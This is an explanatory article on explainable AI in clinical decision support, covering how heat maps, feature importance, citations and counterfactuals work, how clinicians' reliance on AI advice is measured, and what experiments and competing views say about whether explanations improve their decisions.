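# Whether explanations from AI systems change expert clinicians' decisions and reliance

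## What AI explanations are and how reliance on them is measured

Clinical decision support systems are programs that advise doctors, nurses and other clinicians about individual patients. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), such as models trained on past scans or records and language models that answer in prose. These systems produce a recommendation (a diagnosis, probability, dose or treatment) and often display an explanation next to it, meaning anything intended to show why the system made that recommendation. Researchers call the study of these explanations explainable AI. The hope in medicine is that clinicians who can see the grounds for advice will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

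An emergency doctor might be deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics to a man with a cough and a fever. She thinks his lungs look clear on the chest X-ray, but the software suggests pneumonia and puts a coloured patch over the lower right lung. The patch may help her notice a faint shadow that she had missed. It may instead cover an ordinary crossing of rib and blood vessel and lead her to think she sees a shadow. Or the suggested diagnosis may change her mind, and would have done so without the patch. Her prescription alone would not show which of these had happened.

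### How the common kinds of explanation are made

The coloured patch is a heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described one common way to compute it. The method works on convolutional neural networks, image models that pass a picture through many layers of small pattern detectors. In the last such layer, each detector *k* yields a grid of numbers *A*ₖ, which records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the picture. The software picks one diagnosis and calculates how much the network's score *y* for that diagnosis would change if each number in the grid rose slightly. The average of those changes is the detector's weight, *w*ₖ. The software then adds up the weighted grids and sets every negative total to zero:

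*w*ₖ = average over the grid of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Finally, it stretches the result over the original image. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide. The map shows only what raised the score for one chosen diagnosis. If that diagnosis is pneumonia, anything in the image that counted against it disappears, because the method sets negative totals to zero. The colour can show a doctor that the lower right lung raised the score, but not whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or a monitoring wire.

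For data in tables, such as ages, blood pressures and laboratory results, the usual explanation is feature importance, a ranking of the variables that most influenced the output. It is the most common kind of explanation in the field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found it in 58 of 82 user studies, using a broad definition that includes many heat maps. The most common method in the review was SHAP, which divides the difference between a patient's score and the model's average prediction among the variables. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. With either method, a clinician might see that a high lactate added twelve points to a patient's sepsis risk and a normal temperature subtracted three.

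Those numbers describe the model but are easily misread as describing the disease. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, warn that SHAP and LIME show correlations and do not establish causes. In their example, a long hospital stay is associated with a higher risk of deterioration, but clinicians cannot act on that fact. They also note that different methods can disagree about the same patient. Because vital signs move together, one method may rank respiratory rate highest and another oxygen flow, though both reflect the same breathing problem.

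Similar-case retrieval is closer to how clinicians talk to one another. The model converts each scan or record into a list of numbers, and the software finds the past patients whose lists are closest to the new patient's and shows their cases with the confirmed diagnoses. The clinician can then compare the cases by eye. However, similarity is based on the model's numbers, so two scans may be matched because they came from the same machine. The displayed cases also may not have contributed to the recommendation.

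A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to a patient's data that would have changed the model's output. Software usually finds this change by search, and might report that the sepsis alert would not have fired had the lactate been 1.8 instead of 4.1. This shows where the model's threshold lies, but not whether lowering the lactate would help the patient. Brankovic and colleagues add that counterfactuals are hard to validate, because someone has to judge whether the imagined patient is clinically possible, and that they may take too much time and attention in intensive care. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found them in only 8 of their 82 studies.

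Language models have added two further kinds of explanation. One is written reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before its answer or a justification after it. A clinician can check this text line by line against what she knows of the patient, and may notice that the model missed a symptom or got a drug interaction wrong. However, the written steps are not necessarily what led the model to its answer.

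The other is citation, which gives the reader sources to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant named CORA that cites its sources. For each question, a language model plans a search of guidelines, a textbook or case reports and retrieves the 50 passages closest in content to the question. If it rates these as insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to twice more. A ranking program then passes the best ten passages to the model that writes the answer, with instructions to use only those passages and to list the ones it used. A cited passage can still concern the right disease without supporting the answer. The physicians who tested CORA judged that only about 61% of the individual cited sources supported the answer.

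### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has serious consequences. Their example is a system with a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator will produce explanations like the ones people write, regardless of how the model reached its output.

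In the X-ray example, a highlighted patch over the lower right lung looks plausible because pneumonia often settles there. But the patch would be unfaithful if the network had actually responded to a letter in the corner of the film that marks portable machines, which hospitals use for sicker patients. A faithful map would highlight the corner. It would look absurd, but it would be much more useful because the doctor could see that the recommendation rested on a bad reason.

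A clinician cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. She would need to understand the model already, and then, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, she would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness instead intervene, for instance by erasing the regions that a heat map marks as important and checking whether the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass every such test, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose some information. They prefer to grade faithfulness by degree.

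Better decisions also do not prove that an explanation is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. An experiment on clinicians' decisions therefore tests whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful.

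### Reliance and how to calculate it

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI system's recommendation. It is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. Engineers and psychologists who study alarms define reliance more narrowly, which can confuse people who read both literatures. They use "compliance" to mean acting when the alarm sounds, as when a nurse goes to the bed after a sepsis alert, and "reliance" to mean not acting when the alarm is silent, as when she skips an extra check because no alert has come.

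Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Most of the others counted only cases in which the person and the AI had initially disagreed. This narrower count reflects an ethical difference between an AI system that talks a doctor out of a correct diagnosis and one that only shares her existing error.

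When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers often use the weight of advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, defined it as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's that the person moves. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it fully. One of Yaniv's questions was the year in which the Suez Canal opened. A respondent who first guessed 1905, saw an adviser's guess of 1830 and settled on 1880 would have moved 25 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.33. In Yaniv's first study, 30 students gave other students' advice a mean weight of 0.27, and the more knowledgeable students gave it less weight. The measure captures how far people moved, not whether they should have. The canal opened in 1869,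 so the ideal weight in this example would have been 0.48.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to intensive care doctors who prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug in a simulated ward. In this setting, whether a weight near 1 is good or dangerous depends on whether the suggested dose is safe.

For decisions that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures. The person answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. Cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start drop out, because nobody can tell there who relied on whom. The rest give

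relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. If they always followed the advice instead, they would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR.

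A good AI system is rarely wrong, so the denominator of RSR is small. The 46 physicians who tested CORA made 736 decisions, but the physician was initially right and CORA wrong in only 48 of them. Chanda and colleagues estimated RSR at 64.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. Schemmer and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing cases so that their AI system, normally 86% accurate, was right exactly half the time. This makes RSR easier to estimate, but total accuracy in the experiment can't be used to predict total accuracy in use.

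### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measures fit together. Suppose a clinician and an AI system each judge the same 100 cases with a yes-or-no diagnosis. The AI is right in 80 and the clinician alone in 70, and their errors are independent. The clinician is then right in 56 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. Suppose also that she never changes her answer when it matches the AI's.

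| Clinician's first answer | AI's recommendation | Final answer | Cases without an explanation | Cases with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (useful correction) | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (underreliance) | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept her answer) | 10 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (harmful reversal) | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |
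| Total right | | | 78 | 81 |

With the explanation, RAIR rises from 12 of 24 (50%) to 18 of 24 (75%), and RSR falls from 10 of 14 (71%) to 7 of 14 (50%). The clinician gets three more answers right overall, but she abandons a right diagnosis in seven cases instead of four. Someone who looked only at accuracy would call the explanation a success and miss that it made her worse at resisting bad advice.

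If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner, but RAIR and RSR stay the same, the AI could correct her in only 15 cases per 100 and mislead her in 35. She gets 67.5 right per 100 without the explanation and 63.75 with it. The explanation previously added three right answers but now reduces the total by about four. Both totals are below the 70 she would reach alone, so the AI's recommendation does harm even without an explanation. At these rates, the explanation makes no difference to her total when the AI is right two times in three. A real clinician who noticed the decline might grow warier, which would change the rates too.

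Experiments have found a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than people who saw only feature importance. Their RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The intervals are wide and the two comparisons use different baselines, so the result is much stronger evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

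### Why trust, agreement and accuracy are different outcomes

Many studies of explanations ask users how much they trust the system. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 29 healthcare studies that measured trust and 2 that measured reliance. Trust and reliance do not always match. Schemmer and colleagues describe a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. A customer may also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

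The evidence suggests ratings are a poor measure of behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, which leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. Nagendran and colleagues asked 19 intensive care doctors to rate the usefulness of four explanations and tracked their eye movements as they worked. The average rating was high, at 3.2 out of 4, but the study found no relation between the ratings and how often the doctors looked at each explanation, though with so few doctors it could have missed a weak one.

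Agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, does measure behaviour, but it rises whether people accept good advice or bad. In the invented example, the explanation raises agreement from 78 cases to 87 but adds only three correct answers. With the 50% AI, agreement rises by about 11 cases while correct answers fall by about four. Accuracy shows whether decisions improved overall, but it doesn't show the reversals that an improvement can include.

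A higher "appropriate reliance" score does not necessarily show that people have become better at judging when to follow an AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. One would expect these results if people had simply become a little more willing to follow an AI that was usually right, so they are not evidence that people had learned to tell good advice from bad.

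### The comparison that isolates an explanation

To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare people who receive a recommendation and an explanation with people who receive the same recommendation alone. Comparing them with unaided clinicians is not enough. In the invented example, the clinician gets 70 cases right alone, 78 with the recommendation, and 81 with both the recommendation and the explanation. Without the recommendation-only condition, researchers would find a gain of 11 cases and might attribute all of it to the explanation, which added only three.

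Researchers often cannot tell which part of an AI system's output changed clinicians' decisions. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers and citations. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group saw the answers without citations, so the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether the answers or the citations produced the gain. They also cannot rule out that some physicians improved only because they had a second chance to think. Nagendran and colleagues showed four explanations on one screen, so they could assess only the combined effect. They estimate that separating the four would have taken at least ten experimental groups.

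Schemmer and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations, but their participants were crowd workers trying to spot fake hotel reviews. One group of 100 saw the AI's verdict, and another of 99 saw the verdict with the most influential words highlighted. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Trust was almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so trust ratings alone would have suggested that the highlights had no effect. Final accuracy did not differ significantly, at 53.9% without highlights and 56.3% with them, but the change from each group's own first answers was significantly better with highlights. The highlights seem to have helped people accept some corrections, but neither group did significantly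 better than its members had done alone.

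## Four views of what explanations do to clinical decisions

Supporters of explanations expect both RAIR and RSR to rise when a recommendation comes with a reason. Some sceptics expect a reason to make bad advice as persuasive as good advice, while others expect experts to largely ignore it. A fourth group thinks hospitals should stop relying on explanations for safety and test the systems more rigorously. The table names each view and gives its prediction for clinicians who see an explanation, compared with those who see the same recommendation alone.

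| View | What an explanation does | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Lets clinicians test the advice against what they know | Rises | Rises |
| Persuasion | Makes the advice more convincing, right or wrong | Rises | Falls |
| Redundancy | Adds little for an expert who has seen the recommendation | No change | No change |
| Validation | Cannot reliably expose errors in single cases, so testing must do so | No dependable gain | No dependable gain |

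### The checking view

A doctor who sees only "sepsis risk 80%" can accept the number or ignore it. Suppose the software also shows that a lactate of 4.1 accounts for most of the score. If she knows the patient had a seizure twenty minutes ago, she has reason to doubt the warning, because a seizure alone can raise lactate. If she had missed the lactate result, she has reason to accept the warning. Because explanations let doctors check the advice, this view predicts that doctors will reject more bad advice and accept more good advice.

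Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think this works better for health records than for images. Unlike a glucose value, a single pixel has no clear meaning by itself, so a heat map leaves the doctor unsure what the model detected. With a record, she may also notice that the model treated a laboratory result she finds worrying as harmless.

Clinicians seem to want reasons they can check. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that uses patients' questionnaires to suggest one of four treatments. The psychologists valued seeing what counted for and against each suggestion because it resembled their own reasoning. They would trust the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an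 interview. The patient records were synthetic and the study was about trust, so it cannot show whether the psychologists would have caught the model's errors.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) takes a stricter version of the view. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify, and that its faithfulness to the model matters much less for a single decision. The paper's main example, which resembles an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on the effort of checking, is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the system draws the route, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

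Even an inaccurate AI system can be useful if its explanations make its answers easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a system that classifies only 10% of images correctly, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who classifies 80% correctly alone would accept the AI's answer in that 10% of cases and classify the other 90% herself. She would get 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

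To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people also achieved complementary performance on them with only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score.

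The pattern is weaker evidence for the checking view than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were published, and only one of the 29 tasks, choosing a treatment for sepsis, was clinical. Complementary performance also does not require better resistance to bad advice. In the invented example in the previous section, the clinician got 81 cases right with explanations, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 70 for her alone, even though her RSR fell.

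Fok and Weld are pessimistic about medicine, which they list among the fields where the usual explanations do not allow verification. A model can give a believable reason for a wrong diagnosis, as when it highlights a real shadow that is not pneumonia. If it gives a bad reason for a correct diagnosis, the doctor may reject the diagnosis or have to work through the case from the beginning. Some outcomes are also partly random, so nobody can confirm from one patient's chart that her risk of dying is 30%.

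Diagnosis may also resemble a harder maze that Fok and Weld describe, where the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route. A route drawn to one exit does not show whether another exit is closer. They conjecture that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. In a clinic, this would mean showing the evidence for the rival diagnoses as well as for the recommended one.

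If RSR failed to rise even when clinicians could easily check the explanation against the chart, that would be strong evidence against the checking view. The same result with a heat map that clinicians could not check would count against the general view but not against Fok and Weld's version. Their version is therefore hard to refute unless researchers rate how checkable an explanation is before they run the experiment, because its defenders could otherwise dismiss any failure by saying that the explanation was not checkable.

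### The persuasion view

People may think an adviser is competent simply because it gives a reason. If clinicians do this, a fluent justification for the wrong antibiotic will persuade them about as well as one for the right antibiotic. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

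Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, worry that explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call this "ersatz understanding", in which a doctor reads a rationale produced after the fact and believes she now understands the model better. Fok and Weld add two other ways an explanation can lead to the same result. It can feed confirmation bias if it matches the doctor's intuition, and it can anchor her to the AI's answer if she sees it before forming her own opinion.

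Afroogh and colleagues also cite an experiment with 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw biased advice with explanations. But this drop is relative to clinicians who had no AI advice, so it does not show whether the explanations made the biased advice more harmful.

Persuasion can still improve accuracy if the AI is good enough. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right and *c* the share that the clinician gets right alone, and suppose that their errors are independent. An explanation that raises RAIR and lowers RSR then adds right answers overall when

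(rise in RAIR) × *a*(1 − *c*) > (fall in RSR) × *c*(1 − *a*)

In the invented example, RAIR rose by 25 points and RSR fell by 21. Given those changes, a clinician who is right 70% of the time benefits if the AI is right in more than 67% of cases, while one who is right 90% of the time benefits only if the AI is right in more than about 89%. The same changes are therefore more likely to harm the better clinician, who makes fewer errors that the AI could correct and more correct decisions that it could overturn.

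Fok and Weld object to treating every acceptance of wrong advice as a failure. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person, regardless of the outcome in a particular case. This is a fair objection to judging a clinician by her RSR alone. But it does little to defend persuasive explanations, because in their example the AI's record already justifies deferring to it.

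The persuasion view would be wrong if RAIR rose and RSR did not fall. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment came close to this pattern, but it was too imprecise to rule out a real fall in RSR. A more direct test would give some clinicians an empty or irrelevant explanation. If the persuasion view is right, they should follow the advice about as often as clinicians who see a real explanation.

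### The redundancy view

Experts may already know most of what an explanation contains. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good heat map highlights the lesion she has already seen but does not help her make that decision.

The recommendation itself does tell the clinician something new, which is whether a system with a known record agrees with her. If it disagrees, she may look again, with or without a heat map. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) make the related point that a physician who doubts that a patient is at high risk gets little reason to change her mind from the highlighted features, even if they look relevant.

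Clinicians may also not want to spend time on explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports the argument that they would rather make good use of information from a trusted source than fully understand how the source produced it. Fok and Weld mention a similar hypothesis, that people often do not engage with explanations at all. If so, the quality of an explanation would hardly matter.

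The redundancy view predicts that the recommendation will change decisions but that adding an explanation will change neither RAIR nor RSR. Finding no effect is not enough to confirm this, because a study as small as the one of the dermatology assistant CORA could easily miss an important change in RSR. Supporters would need to name the smallest change that matters, perhaps five points, and run an experiment large enough to rule out anything bigger.

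They would also need to look beyond averages, since an average effect of zero can hide junior doctors who benefit and senior doctors who do worse. This is a real possibility, because Kelly and colleagues cite work in which explanations supported less experienced staff but also took effort and risked confirmation bias.

### The validation view

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard that much of medicine does not meet. Doctors often don't understand the body as well as engineers understand the forces that keep a bridge standing. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. In his view, evidence that a treatment works matters more than a theory of why it works.

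Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London therefore wants developers to test each AI system for a specific task, compare it with existing care and keep auditing it after release. He argues that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk unless some other benefit makes up for the loss. Hatherley and colleagues quote him as calling a blanket preference for such models a "lethal prejudice".

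In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue, according to Cinà and colleagues' summary, that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but not judge its output for one patient. Users too often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. For example, a doctor looking at a heat map will probably guess that the model relied on whatever would have mattered to her. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on rigorous validation rather than on such explanations.

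Some well-known successes of explanation methods fit this distinction. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest, and COVID-19 models that relied on the letter marking the right side of an X-ray. Researchers found these faults while studying the models, not while deciding how to treat a patient.

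Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, restated the validation view in 2026. They propose that panels of experts in each field use standard tests and audit trails to certify how well a system performs. Clinicians and patients could then rely on certified systems much as people take acetaminophen, whose mechanism scientists do not fully understand. They also see a role for studying how models work internally, but as a tool for developers and researchers.

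They also argue that explaining one model with a simpler one is self-defeating. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was not a black box and needed no explanation. If it does not, explaining how the two are related takes a third model, and so on without end. But this argument would also rule out street maps, which leave out most of a city but are usable without a second map to explain them. An incomplete explanation can likewise still expose a particular error.

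The validation view is partly about policy, so no single pair of RAIR and RSR values would refute it. It would be much weaker if explanations helped clinicians catch the remaining errors of a model that had passed validation in their own hospital, without making them reject more of its good advice.

### Replies to the validation view

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model does not necessarily help patients. Clinicians have to use its output well, and they may ignore or misread a system they do not understand. A less accurate model could therefore lead to better health, and a preference for accurate black boxes might itself be the lethal prejudice. But their argument mainly supports models simple enough to understand directly. They criticize explanations added afterwards as uncertain and often incomplete.

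Other critics reject the comparison with drugs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One objection in their review is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors she weighed and can hold back if, for example, her patient is very unlike the people in the trials. Another is that trial results for drugs carry over to new settings better than those for AI models. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

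Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data, if the developers disclose who those people were. They add that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. The Thai example supports them, because the hospital needed to test the system under its own lighting, and a heat map would not have replaced that test.

A pneumonia model from the 1990s is a harder case for the validation view. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma. London replied that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be using the model for a decision it hadn't been validated for. That is true, but somebody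 has to think of testing for the problem, and seeing asthma listed as a protective factor is a good way to prompt the test.

In December 2025, Cinà and colleagues argued for using both explanations and validation. They accept that explanations cannot replace validation and that clinicians need training to avoid confirmation bias. But trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial, and clinicians could use them to spot and report faults after release. Both hopes are reasonable, but Cinà and colleagues report no experiment in which clinicians caught more errors this way.

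*“Just” accuracy?* (2022) replies to London on different grounds, arguing that hospitals need explainable systems to allocate scarce resources fairly. That argument could hold even if explanations never changed a clinician's decision.

### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether an explanation adds anything to a recommendation. Under the redundancy view, it adds little for experts, while under both the checking and persuasion views, it leads clinicians to accept more good advice. A rise in RAIR would therefore count against the redundancy view, but it would not show whether clinicians had checked the advice or merely believed it.

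To tell whether explanations help clinicians check the AI or persuade them to agree with it, researchers need cases in which the clinician starts out right and the AI is wrong. They also need more than one kind of error, because an explanation may reveal that the model relied on a marker in the corner of an X-ray but make its misreading of a shadow more convincing. An experiment that includes only one of these errors could favour either view, depending on which it includes.

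The views also differ on whether expertise protects clinicians. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task, so on the checking view specialists should often benefit more than novices, while on the redundancy view specialists should benefit least. The persuasion view implies that specialist training offers little protection against a convincing reason. Researchers could test these predictions by giving specialists and junior doctors the same cases and advice.

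How software presents its advice may matter as well. If explanations fail because clinicians anchor on the AI's answer or do not engage with its reasons, it might help to ask for the clinician's own diagnosis first, or to show evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one. If such changes raised RSR, some of the failures that people attribute to explanations would be failures of design. Supporters of the validation view could still doubt that a better interface makes up for a poorly tested model.

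Finally, it is unclear how closely experiments resemble practice. A doctor on a busy ward may have less time to check an explanation than a volunteer in a vignette study, which would favour persuasion or redundancy. But she can examine the patient, repeat the lactate test or call a colleague, which gives her more ways to find out that the advice is wrong.

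## Whether an explanation adds anything to the recommendation itself

Clinicians often change their decisions when they see an AI system's recommendation, but in most experiments, adding an explanation hardly changes their decisions further. The exceptions include one experiment in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer slightly better when they also saw an explanation, and another in which breast cancer clinicians did worse. The explanations in these experiments were heat maps, feature importance and similar fixed displays, and the systems were image and prediction models rather than chatbots.

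### How much of a gain belongs to the recommendation

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies from before mid-November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance, 6 mixed results, 4 no change and 1 a decline. The baseline for "better" could be either an AI system without explanations or no AI at all, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the explanations.

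In an experiment described by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's diagnosis, and 88.5% with the diagnosis and a heat map. The review counts this as a positive result because accuracy rose six points overall, but 5.2 of those points came with the diagnosis alone. The heat map added 0.8 points, or one more correct scan for every five surgeons, and this gain was not statistically significant. Some surgeons changed their decisions after seeing the heat maps, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

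Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. Three of the eight reported clinicians' diagnoses, and the explanations did not help in any of them. One was the neurosurgeon experiment. In another, emergency physicians kept to their own diagnoses after seeing AI predictions with heat maps during real shifts. In the third, a breast cancer experiment, accuracy fell. The other five mostly examined whether people understood, trusted or liked the explanations. Adding heat maps to AI predictions also did not improve accuracy in a smaller experiment with 16 orthopaedists, which was not among the eight.

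The same pattern appears in treatment decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 86 intensive care doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a computer, each doctor prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. The doctors had no advice for some patients, saw what their peers had prescribed for others, and saw doses from the AI Clinician for the rest. The AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, gave its doses either alone or with feature importance as an explanation.

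When doctors saw only the AI's dose, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from those of doctors without advice. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Doctors took about 79 seconds per patient with the dose alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so if they checked the reasons against the patient's chart, they did it very quickly.

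These shifts show that doctors were influenced, but not whether their decisions improved. Nagendran and colleagues counted a 50 ml shift as the same size in either direction, and doctors do not agree on the right doses for sepsis, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the results.

### Was there a ceiling effect?

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommended dose alone may have moved most doctors as far as they were willing to go. If so, even a good explanation could not have increased its influence, and the experiment would provide little evidence about explanations when doctors resist the advice.

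The doctors' attitudes give little sign of such a ceiling. When asked how likely they were to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, doctors in training averaged 2.55 out of 5 and consultants 2.16. But attitudes are weak evidence, because doctors who were more positive about AI did not follow the system's doses significantly more closely. A better test would record each doctor's own dose before showing the AI's, then measure how much of the difference remained after the recommendation. In this experiment, the doctors prescribed only once per patient.

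The explanations may have had no effect for other reasons. The doctors may have tired of repeated decisions and settled on a quick rule about whether to use the explanations. A list of influential variables may also give too little information to persuade anyone. Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not make physiological sense, which suggests that they read the explanations and were unconvinced. That would be a failure of these particular explanations rather than a ceiling effect.

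Doctors in training rated the explanations 2.22 out of 5 for usefulness and consultants rated them 1.97, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. In a later eye-tracking study by the same research group, doctors rated explanations much more highly, but their ratings again did not match their behaviour. A hospital that chose between systems by asking doctors which explanations they found useful could therefore easily choose badly.

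### Trust can change without better diagnoses

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that looks for features dermatologists use to distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole, such as black dots near the edge. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, and explains its diagnosis by naming the features and outlining them on the image. Because the diagnosis follows from the features by a fixed rule, the explanation reflects how the system reached it more faithfully than most explanations do.

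In 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same set of lesions in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and then to 73.2% with the explanation. The second increase was not significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than in the second round, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

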